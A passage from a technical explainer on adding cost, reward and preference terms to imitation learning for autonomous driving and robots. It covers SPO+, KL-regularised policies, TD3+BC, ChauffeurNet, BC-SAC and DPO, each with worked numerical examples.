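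Parekh and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn and how accurately the designers want the robot to learn it. Their method estimates the best performance achievable on each behaviour and adjusts the weights so that the policy comes about equally close to it on all of them. This accounts for difficulty, but the accuracy each behaviour needs depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the frequencies do not measure.

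Weighting demonstrations by danger does not distinguish between wrong actions, even if the weights reflect the danger perfectly. In the earlier example, policies A and B both braked with probability 0.90, but B put most of the remaining probability on steering into oncoming traffic. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises it from 0.105 to 10.5 for both policies, so they still tie. Weights on a language model's tokens have the same limitation. A larger weight strengthens the training signal to match the expert's label, but ranking the alternative actions requires a separate penalty for each one, as in Elkan's matrix.

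### Scoring a prediction by the decision it leads to

Some systems predict quantities that an optimiser then minimises. A navigation app might predict the travel time on every road and compute the fastest route. Training usually minimises the squared error of the predicted times. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposes scoring the resulting decision instead.

Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $w^*(c)$ the best decision when the costs are $c$. The *SPO loss*, short for "smart predict-then-optimise", is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one:

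$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Researchers also call this quantity *regret*. With two routes, $w$ is $(1,0)$ for the first and $(0,1)$ for the second. Suppose the routes really take 10 and 14 minutes.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Squared error | Route chosen | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction P | 12.5 | 12 | 10.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Prediction Q | 5 | 20 | 61 | 1 | 0 |

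Prediction P has about a sixth of the squared error of Q, but a driver who follows P takes the slower route and loses 4 minutes. Q is badly wrong about both routes but still ranks the faster one first.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) argues that accuracy and good decisions do not inherently conflict. Its method starts from the gradient of squared error and removes the parts that don't affect the decision. For example, adding five minutes to both predicted times would make them less accurate but wouldn't change which route is chosen.

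#### A loss that gradient descent can use

The SPO loss has the same drawback as a count of collisions. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a surrogate, *SPO+*, that slopes towards better decisions and is never smaller than the SPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\{(c - 2\hat c)^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

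where $S$ is the set of feasible decisions. The two-route case is much simpler. If route 1 is better by a true gap $g$ and the model predicts a gap $\hat g$, SPO+ equals $\max(0,\ g - 2\hat g)$. Here $g = 4$. Prediction P has $\hat g = -0.5$ and an SPO+ loss of 5, while Q has $\hat g = 15$ and a loss of 0. The loss reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one, so training pushes for a safety margin beyond merely choosing the right route.

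A surrogate is *Fisher consistent* if minimising it also minimises the loss that matters, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is Fisher consistent when there is more than one feasible decision, only one decision is best for the average costs, and the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean.

The symmetry condition is a serious restriction where disasters are rare. Suppose that waiting behind a lorry always costs 1, while overtaking costs nothing 99 times in 100 and 1,000 the other time. Waiting is clearly better, with an expected cost of 1 against 10. Let $\hat g$ be the predicted advantage of overtaking. The expected SPO+ loss is

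$$0.99\max(0,\ 1 - 2\hat g) + 0.01\max(0,\ 999 + 2\hat g)$$

As $\hat g$ rises towards 0.5, the first term falls 99 times as fast as the second rises. Their sum is smallest at $\hat g = 0.5$, so the system overtakes. A little random noise in the costs would make the distribution continuous without changing this choice. Squared error does better because the model then predicts the true average advantage, −9, and the system waits.

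Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that squared error on costs is also Fisher consistent. It leads a model to predict the average costs, which are all the optimiser needs when total cost is a weighted sum. The argument for SPO+ is that real models cannot represent every relationship in the data. In one example, they fitted straight lines to the curved costs of two routes. The least-squares lines followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so the system switched routes too early or too late. The SPO lines looked nothing like the data but gave the correct route for all 20 training points. In their shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model fitted reality less well.

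Consistency also describes a limit that no finite dataset reaches. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, study what an approximately minimised surrogate guarantees. For squared error, they cite an earlier result that the excess cost of decisions is at most

$$D_S \sqrt{\text{excess squared error}}$$

where $D_S$ is the largest distance between two feasible decisions, or $\sqrt{2}$ with two routes. To guarantee an average excess of no more than 0.1 minutes, the squared error must come within 0.005 of its minimum. A guarantee ten times as tight requires an excess squared error 100 times smaller. Liu and Grigas prove a bound with the same square-root form for SPO+ in problems such as route-finding, under conditions on the distribution of costs.

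Keeping errors in predicted costs small enough limits the harm, whereas even a small error in an ordinary imitation learner's predicted actions can put a car over the edge of the road. Liu (2026) still warns in *Decision-Focused Learning* that better predictive accuracy does not generally produce better decisions, since a worst-case guarantee does not show which of two imperfect models will make better ones.

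*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) describes a Fisher-consistent surrogate that cuts training time by orders of magnitude by not running the optimiser during training. Most methods minimise average regret, which can be low even when a few decisions are terrible, as long as many others are good. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of regret instead.

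#### When training on decisions turns back into imitation

SPO training can lose the information about cost that justifies it. Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, trace the problem to the size of the predicted numbers. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of SPO+ is

$$w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)$$

Multiplying all the predicted costs by 1,000 leaves the chosen route unchanged, so the choice of route does not stop them from growing during training. If $\hat c$ becomes very large, subtracting $c$ makes no difference and the second term becomes $w^*(\hat c)$, the route the model chooses. The gradient then compares the best route with the chosen one, as in a standard imitation loss.

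If the model predicts 5,000 minutes for route 1 and 4,000 for route 2, it gets the same correction whether route 2 is really 4 minutes slower or 900 minutes slower. If the predictions are very small, the second term becomes $w^*(-c)$, the worst decision, and the gradient does not depend on what the model predicted.

Spitzer and Sanson propose shrinking large predictions before computing the gradient, without changing the decision. In tests on six benchmark problems, this reduced the regret of SPO training from 21.2% to 15.4% on one and by about two percentage points on two others, but slightly increased it on the remaining three. They acknowledge that these results don't prove that the gains came from fixing this fault.

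The benefit of decision-focused training varied in the same tests. On one shortest-path problem, SPO without the correction had a regret of 8.4%, compared with 19.8% for squared error. On another, squared error had the lower regret, at 15.3% compared with 21.2%. The differences on the other four problems were under four percentage points.

### Someone has to supply the costs

All these methods require known costs. SPO training needs the true cost of every option in each past case, such as the travel time on roads that the driver did not take. A traffic service may have that information, but a file of demonstrations does not include it.

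An expert's past errors may indicate the value of $a$. Zellner rearranged the LINEX formula to estimate it from a forecaster's average error and the variance of the outcome. If a driver aims for a line but stops 0.5 m short on average, with a variance of 0.25 square metres, the estimate is $a = 2 \times 0.5/0.25 = 4$ per metre. This assumes that the driver has a LINEX loss and minimises it. Zellner's example was a survey in which almost all forecasters had underestimated inflation. He wrote that past errors alone could not show whether the forecasters were irrational, the period was unusual, or the bias was a sensible response to errors in one direction being worse than errors in the other.

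The right penalties for errors can differ between roads. Of the two roads with identical recordings, for example, road 1 had the danger on the left and road 2 had it on the right. Suppose engineers design the loss for road 1 and penalise a metre of error to the left 99 times as heavily as a metre to the right. If the expert's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the policy learns to keep 0.47 m to the right of the expert's average path. With a penalty of 1 per metre of error on the safe side, the expected penalties are as follows.

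| | Road 1 (left is dangerous) | Road 2 (right is dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric loss, no lean | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Loss designed for road 1 | 0.5 | 46 |

On road 2 the fixed asymmetry is almost six times as costly as no asymmetry at all.

Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case. Approving a fraudulent card payment, for example, costs the bank the amount of that payment, which the bank can read from the transaction. A car has no such figure, so it would have to work out what is on each side of it and what each manoeuvre would lead to, for instance by simulating the manoeuvres and scoring the results.

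## Adding reward and value terms to imitation

If engineers can score the likely results of a manoeuvre, they can add that score to training alongside the matching loss. This reward term depends on consequences, such as a collision or a wheel off the road, not on agreement with the expert.

The simplest combination adds the policy's expected cost to the cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight $w$. With $a_E$ for the expert label, the loss is

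$$L = -\ln \pi(a_E \mid s) + w \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, C(s,a)$$

Policies A and B from the earlier example had the same cross-entropy, 0.105, but expected costs of 1.09 and 9.01. With $w = 0.1$, the combined loss is 0.21 for A and 1.01 for B, so they no longer tie.

The new term also changes which errors training corrects most strongly. Cross-entropy alone pushes down policy A's score for the harmless shoulder nine times as hard as its score for oncoming traffic. The gradient of expected cost pushes each score down in proportion to the action's probability times the amount by which its cost exceeds the policy's average. For oncoming traffic that is $0.01 \times (100 - 1.09) \approx 0.99$, and for the shoulder it is almost zero. With $w = 0.1$, the total push is 0.109 against oncoming traffic and 0.089 against the shoulder.

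### How far to depart from the copied policy

Engineers often copy the expert first and bring in the reward afterwards. To preserve what the policy has learned, they penalise it for moving away from the copy. Let $\pi_0$ be the copied policy and $V(a)$ the value of action $a$, which here is its cost with the sign reversed. The new policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,V(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

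The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the copied policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. The marginal benefit of extra probability must therefore be the same for every action, which means that for some constant $c$

$$V(a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = c$$

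Solving for $\pi(a)$, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{V(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{V(b)/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each action's old probability by an exponential factor that shrinks as the action gets worse. For policy B, it gives the following.

| | Value | Copied policy B | $\beta = 100$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
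| Brake | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9544 | 0.9889 |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | −1 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| Swerve into oncoming traffic | −100 | 0.09 | 0.0351 | 0.0007 |
| Expected cost | | 9.01 | 3.52 | 0.08 |

The coefficient $\beta$ has the same units as cost and sets how large a cost difference must be to noticeably change the policy. With $\beta = 20$, a difference of 1 changes the odds between two actions by about 5%, while a difference of 100 changes them by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The policy therefore stays close to the expert's behavior when cost differences are small relative to $\beta$, and shifts toward lower-cost actions as the differences grow.

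The formula can only rescale the probabilities that the copied policy assigns to actions, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. If the policy gives the right manoeuvre a probability of one in a million, a 148-fold increase still leaves it at about one in 7,000.

#### Keeping the demonstrations in the objective

Other methods leave out the copied policy and keep the demonstrations themselves in the objective. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's probabilities, they maximise

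$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,V(a) + \lambda \sum_a \pi_E(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

The second term is the log-likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises. By the same argument about moving probability, $V(a) + \lambda\,\pi_E(a)/\pi(a)$ must equal some constant $\nu$ for every action with a positive probability, so

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\, \pi_E(a)}{\nu - V(a)}$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives both solutions in a study of the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose search turns out to approximate this second one. No simple formula gives $\nu$, but a bisection search finds it quickly, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses Newton's method.

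The second form reduces the probability of terrible actions less. If $\pi_E$ had policy B's probabilities and $\lambda$ were 20, then $\nu$ would be about 18.5, and the new probabilities would be 0.975, 0.010 and 0.015. The fatal swerve would be more than 20 times as probable as under the Kullback–Leibler penalty with $\beta = 20$. As the swerve becomes more harmful, its probability falls only in inverse proportion to the harm, so the expected harm levels off at $\lambda\,\pi_E = 1.8$, whereas under the exponential formula it goes to zero.

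However, no competent driver steers into oncoming traffic 9% of the time. If the expert always brakes and braking has the highest value, always braking is optimal under the log-likelihood form, whereas the Kullback–Leibler form scales down the learner's existing errors. A real network trained with the log-likelihood form will still not reach its optimum, so the value term influences how the network distributes the remaining probability among the other actions.

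The two forms also behave differently when the values favour something the expert never does. If another action's value exceeds that of braking by more than $\lambda$, the log-likelihood form moves probability to that action, even if its probability was zero. This lets the learner improve on the expert, but a wrong reward can also produce entirely new behaviour.

The log-likelihood term has no direct influence in situations missing from the recordings, so the reward dominates there. The Kullback–Leibler penalty applies in every situation the learner reaches, and keeps the learner close to a copied policy whose choices in unfamiliar situations may be arbitrary.

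### Where the values come from

So far the values were given. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. One network learns to predict $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after an action, and the policy then maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

averaged over the recorded pairs of situation and action. The first term comes from an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm called TD3 and the second is ordinary squared error, hence the name TD3+BC.

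Near the label, where $Q$ is roughly a straight line, the best action is the label shifted by $\lambda/2$ times the slope of $Q$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and value falls by 0.6 for each metre the car moves left. The policy then drives 0.3 m to the right of the expert's path. If the danger is on the right, the slope reverses and so does the shift. A fixed asymmetric loss could not reverse its shift, which is why the loss designed for road 1 did so badly on road 2.

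The balance between the imitation and value terms depends on the scale of the reward. With actions between −1 and 1, the squared error per component is at most 4, but $Q$ can be any size. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set $\lambda$ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of $Q$, so multiplying all rewards by 1,000 leaves the balance unchanged.

"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested TD3+BC on 15 sets of recordings of simulated walking and running bodies, made by controllers of varying skill. Its normalised scores totalled 979, against 595 for behaviour cloning. On expert recordings, the two methods scored about the same for two of the three bodies, so the value term helped most when the recordings included poor demonstrations. Removing the cloning term greatly reduced performance on most of the datasets.

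The value network has to estimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and an unconstrained policy favors actions whose values are overestimated. TD3 already keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reduces overestimation before the cloning term limits the policy to familiar actions.

These precautions did not make the policies dependable. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times and found that the worst run scored far below the average for every method that learned from fixed recordings, including their own. Policies that TD3 trained by trial and error were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that policies trained on fixed recordings generalise poorly to new situations.

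The larger difficulty for safety is that careful experts' recordings contain no disasters. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) observes that a value network trained without unsafe outcomes has no explicit signal to separate safe actions from risky ones. Its method lowers the value of actions that are unlikely in the safe data. This keeps the learner close to known safe behavior, but two equally unusual actions get the same penalty, so a harmless action and a fatal one can again get the same value.

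A simulator learned from safe driving can be misleading too. *AD-R1* trains driving planners inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold. World models trained only on safe driving tend to make other vehicles vanish instead of predicting a crash. Reinforcement learning inside such a model lowered one planner's overall NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 85.3. When synthetic accidents made up 20% of the world model's training samples, the planner reached 89.8.

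### Crashes invented for training

Waymo researchers had used synthetic accidents years earlier, in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving to predict the car's next ten positions from a bird's-eye map of the scene. With imitation alone, the car often got stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

Bansal and colleagues first added perturbed examples. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point that rejoined the original. These examples taught the network to recover from drift. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers deliberately kept them.

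They then added losses for bad outcomes. At each future step the network outputs $B(x,y)$, the probability that the car will cover a given pixel of the map. If $\text{Obj}(x,y)$ is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere, the collision loss for a map of $W \times H$ pixels is

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\text{Obj}(x,y)$$

A second loss measures overlap with anything that is not road. Both losses change smoothly with the network's output, so gradient descent can use them, which it can't do with a count of collisions. But they need the perturbed examples, because once the network predicts paths close to those of a human who never crashed, the overlap is nearly zero and the collision loss provides little training signal.

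Bansal and colleagues ran five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each test.

| Training | Passed a parked car | Hit it | Got stuck | Recovered from a bad starting position | Slowed for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| With perturbed examples | 55% | 45% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| With the added losses too | 40% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
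| The same, imitation at half weight | 55% | 45% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 85% |

Adding the outcome losses while keeping the imitation losses at full weight did not reduce crashes into the parked car. There were twelve crashes with the outcome losses and nine without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crashes fell to two only when training ignored the imitation losses on half of the examples. Bansal and colleagues introduced this step to keep the network from imitating the bad driving in the perturbed examples. Halving the weight of the imitation losses on every example gives them the same average weight, but the network still crashed nine times.

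The best version did worse than three of the others behind a slow car, in two cases because it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. The added losses also included one for leaving the expert's path at any speed and two for predicting the surroundings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties for harm. Still, the imitation-only network had the lower average error on 10,000 recorded test examples but was clearly the worse driver. The final version also drove a real car.

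Bansal and colleagues expected that rare and highly interactive situations would require reinforcement learning. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020). They studied moments when a slightly faster oncoming car changes the right decision from "turn" to "wait". A network that responds smoothly to its inputs has difficulty making such an abrupt change. They trained one policy to imitate timid driving and another to imitate aggressive driving, then used reinforcement learning to choose between the two, with a small penalty for every moment of delay and a huge one for a collision. In simulation, switching was safer and more efficient overall than either style alone.

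### Cloning and reward together at Waymo

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of training on a much larger scale. Their data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, joins behaviour cloning to a reinforcement-learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

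The first expectation is over situations the learner itself reaches in a simulator. In this term, $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a bonus for varying its actions. The second expectation is the cloning term, over the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$.

The reward is the sum of two penalties, with distances in metres:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d_{\text{other}} - 1,\; 0), \qquad R_{\text{off-road}} = \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

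Here $d_{\text{other}}$ is the gap to the nearest vehicle. The distance to the road's edge, $d_{\text{edge}}$, is negative on the road and positive off it, and "clip" keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 m from another vehicle gets −0.6, and a car 0.3 m inside the edge gets −0.7. Both penalties start a metre before the harm occurs, so they cover near misses, which a count of crashes would leave out. In a smaller experiment, this graded reward led to fewer failures than a reward of −1 for each safety event. But the gap can't be less than zero, so touching another car gets an immediate reward of −1 per time step at any speed, whether it is a scrape or a head-on collision.

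The reward has no terms for traffic lights, comfort or reaching the destination. Lu and colleagues left those to imitation because a reward for good driving in general is hard to write.

To find difficult scenes, they trained a classifier to predict which segments would lead one of Waymo's planners into a collision or near miss. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments, averaged over three training runs. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, whoever is at fault. Route progress is the distance the policy covers compared with the distance the human driver covered.

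| | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Route progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 55% less often than behaviour cloning and about 40% less often than the other two methods. One of those two, an adversarial method related to GAIL, also trains in the simulator but has no reward for safety.

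#### What else changed

Reward alone produced a car that swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance. Adding imitation recovered much but not all of the lost progress. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to crash in ten seconds, so hesitation may explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain all of it. When Lu and colleagues trained on every segment instead of the hardest tenth, BC-SAC averaged 95% progress, though with wide variation between runs, and failed in 3.72% of the hardest scenes. With the same training data, cloning failed in 9.74% and adversarial imitation in 7.28%. A small reward for progress also increased the distance covered without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the car less safe.

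Across all scenarios, the adversarial method's failure rate was 0.36 percentage points lower than BC-SAC's. That difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that adversarial imitation is safer. It does suggest that the reward gave BC-SAC no clear advantage over adversarial imitation in ordinary traffic.

The kinds of failure changed as well. Lu and colleagues classified a small sample of failures from difficult scenes, 40 for each method.

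| | Adversarial imitation | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object while passing | 16 | 8 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Entering another lane and colliding | 0 | 7 |
| Running a red light and colliding | 2 | 1 |
| Being hit by another road user | 6 | 15 |

Clipping and leaving the road became less common. These are small errors near an edge, which a matching loss barely penalizes. Lane errors appeared, which is consistent with the reward having no term for lanes. Collisions in which another vehicle hit the learner rose from 6 to 15, partly because the other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements. A vehicle that had followed the human driver safely could therefore run into a learner that slowed down. Real drivers would avoid some of these crashes, though probably not all.

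#### Reward or practice?

Unlike cloning, BC-SAC also trains in a simulator, where it learns from the results of its own mistakes. This alone can reduce covariate shift, so comparing the two methods cannot show how much the reward contributed.

The adversarial method helps separate the effect of practice from that of the reward, since it includes practice but no safety reward. On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC's failure rate was 3.2 points lower than cloning's, and the adversarial method achieved about half that reduction. The reward may account for the rest, but the adversarial method and BC-SAC differ in other ways too. The cloning baseline also used a different learning rate and batch size from BC-SAC, and it chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC used continuous values.

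Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. *PerlAD* (2026) trained a planner by reinforcement learning with a reward for distance alone, and the planner got a low driving score. Adding a collision term raised the score, and adding a lane-keeping term raised it again. Every version learned through practice, so the two terms evidently improved driving beyond what practice alone achieved. Performance also rose as more of the training scenes had traffic that reacted to the car, so realistic practice mattered too.

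*AD-R1* ran the opposite test, removing terms from a full reward. Its planner's collision rate was 1.8% before reinforcement learning and 1.6% after. Without the safety penalties, the rate stayed at 1.8%, so on these figures the penalties account for the whole improvement, though a 0.2-point change could be noise. Without the rewards for progress and speed, collisions rose to 2.0% and the overall driving score fell from 89.8 to 76.8. A planner that isn't rewarded for moving may fail to leave a dangerous spot, which would explain why a reward made only of safety terms did not produce the lowest collision rate.

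### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Researchers now commonly train a large network by imitation, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The clearest gains in driving come from long, difficult routes. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs a path. After imitating 3.1 million examples, the model completed none of the 36 routes in a CARLA benchmark without failing, and its driving score was 18.4 out of 100.

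They then froze the main network and trained a small policy to make limited corrections to its path and speed. The reward increased with progress along the route and shrank for lesser faults. A collision or a missed red light incurred a heavy penalty and ended the drive. After 100 million practice samples, collected over about six days in 64 parallel simulators, the car succeeded on a quarter of the routes and scored 39.9. With 10 million samples and smaller batches, training failed to converge and the car scored 12.7, worse than with imitation alone.

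On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of shorter routes that each contain one dangerous event, the gain was much smaller and some safety skills declined. The fairest comparison is with SimLingo, an imitation-trained system built on the same base model.

| | SimLingo (imitation) | CLEAR, same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Routes completed successfully | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
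| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Obeying traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Comfort | 33.7 | 31.1 |

Shi and colleagues chose a reward with the same optimum as the benchmark's score. That score rose slightly, but obedience to traffic signs fell by almost 15 points, although the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs. They have tested the method's closed-loop driving only in simulation.

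*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning after imitation can make the policy drift away from what it learned, and that the copied policy limits how good the result can be. Under the exponential formula, manoeuvres to which the copied policy gives almost no probability remain rare, which is one reason for such a limit. Lian and colleagues instead train the imitation and reinforcement learning parts in parallel, with separate objectives, and report better results than fine-tuning in sequence.

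More imitation does not reliably replace practice. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training it inside reconstructions of real scenes. Among the related variants, the one trained longer to imitate recordings had the lowest open-loop error but added the most at-fault failures in closed-loop tests. The final policy still had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of these, and in 31 of them the policy had arrived before the human, typically by two seconds. This matches the asymmetry in the stopping example, though part of the lead may come from the system's own speed rules.

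Well-chosen demonstrations can provide some of the benefit. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used recordings of human drivers taking over from an automated car. Imitating the takeovers directly raised closed-loop success from 70.9% to 75.3%, and correcting flaws in them before training raised it to 81.6%. In one test, the original system braked too weakly and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

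#### Learning from outcomes on real robots

Robots that handle objects can practise in the real world, because most of their failures do little damage. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained robot arms to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. After each attempt, a person recorded whether it had succeeded. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large fixed penalty at the end if the attempt failed.

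A value network learned from these outcomes to predict how far the robot was from success. The software then estimated each recorded action's advantage over the policy's average action. It labelled the action "positive" if the advantage passed a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and gave the policy that label as an extra input. The policy trained on all the data, including both good and bad attempts, with ordinary imitation losses. In use, the label was always set to "positive", so the robot produced the kind of action associated with better outcomes.

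The training loss was therefore still a matching loss, and information about consequences entered through the label. Amin and colleagues derive the method from a formula closely related to the exponential one. This related formula multiplies the copied policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with an action's chance of being an improvement. The actions people took to correct the robot always counted as positive, which assumes that their corrections were good.

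On the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The reward measured success and speed. Spilling the coffee and dropping a heavy metal part received the same failure penalty, so the values did not favor the milder accident.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this approach lets engineers check each new policy on the robot before collecting more data. It describes learned simulators as useful for predicting risk but not as a replacement for physical measurements or independent safety mechanisms.

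Another option is to train the estimate of danger separately and keep it fixed. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this for small robots with a single camera. One network learned to predict how close a proposed path would come to an obstacle. Its training data included unsafe paths, but the robot did not need to drive them because a laser scanner could measure the clearance along any candidate path. A second network then learned from human demonstrations how to weigh collision risk against progress in each scene. The first network did not change during this stage, so training could not make the policy's paths look safer by changing the risk estimate.

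In a cluttered corridor, the robot collided in 4% of runs, compared with 50% for a system that learned paths directly from demonstrations. In three other comparisons, it collided in 0% to 7% of runs, while a planner with a similar collision model but hand-tuned weights collided in 23% to 70%. The robot's collision model also kept a record of obstacles that had left the camera's view, so the learned weights do not account for the whole difference.

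## Training on unsafe actions that resemble the expert's

A reward term needs a number for every outcome, roughly proportional to the harm. Judging which of two actions is worse is often easier. Several groups therefore look for dangerous actions that are close to the expert's and train the learner to prefer the safe action.

### How a preference pair breaks a tie

A *preference pair* consists of two actions for the same situation: a preferred action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a policy on such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. It starts from the exponential formula for a policy that gains value but pays a price $\beta$ for departing from a copied policy $\pi_0$. Solving that formula for the value gives

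$$V(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every action in the situation. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, then supplies the probability that a judge prefers $a_w$ to $a_l$. It is $\sigma(V(a_w) - V(a_l))$, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant cancels, and the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of what remains:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_0(a_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_0(a_l)}\right)$$

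Nobody has to supply the values themselves, only the order of the two actions.

Policy B from the earlier example braked with probability 0.90, took the shoulder with probability 0.01 and swerved into oncoming traffic with probability 0.09. Suppose we train it with DPO on a single pair that prefers the shoulder to oncoming traffic. If the policy's raw scores can change independently, each gradient step raises the score for the shoulder, lowers the score for oncoming traffic by the same amount, and leaves the score for braking alone. When the probability of taking the shoulder has risen to 0.09 and the probability of swerving into oncoming traffic has fallen to 0.01, the probability of braking is still 0.90, and the policy is identical to policy A. The cross-entropy is 0.105 before and after, while the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ has fallen from 0.69 to 0.012.

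The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can continue past this point. If the total change in the scores were three times as large, the car would swerve onto the shoulder 89% of the time. For this reason, the preferred action is normally a good one, not just the less bad of the two, and engineers usually keep an imitation term in the loss. The pair also doesn't show how serious the rejected action is. "Brake rather than scrape the kerb" and "brake rather than hit the lorry" have the same loss, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the engineers choose.

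### DriveDPO step by step

Shang and colleagues built DriveDPO around that choice. They clustered human drives to produce the planner's 8,192 ready-made trajectories, so each candidate is close to one a person once drove. Whether it is safe depends on the scene.

To judge safety they used the simulator in NAVSIM, the benchmark described earlier, which has about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes. The designers had a reason not to score distance from the human's path: *WAM-Flow* (2026) cites NAVSIM's finding that such distance has a negligible correlation with closed-loop performance. NAVSIM instead computes the *PDM score*, short for "Predictive Driver Model":

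$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

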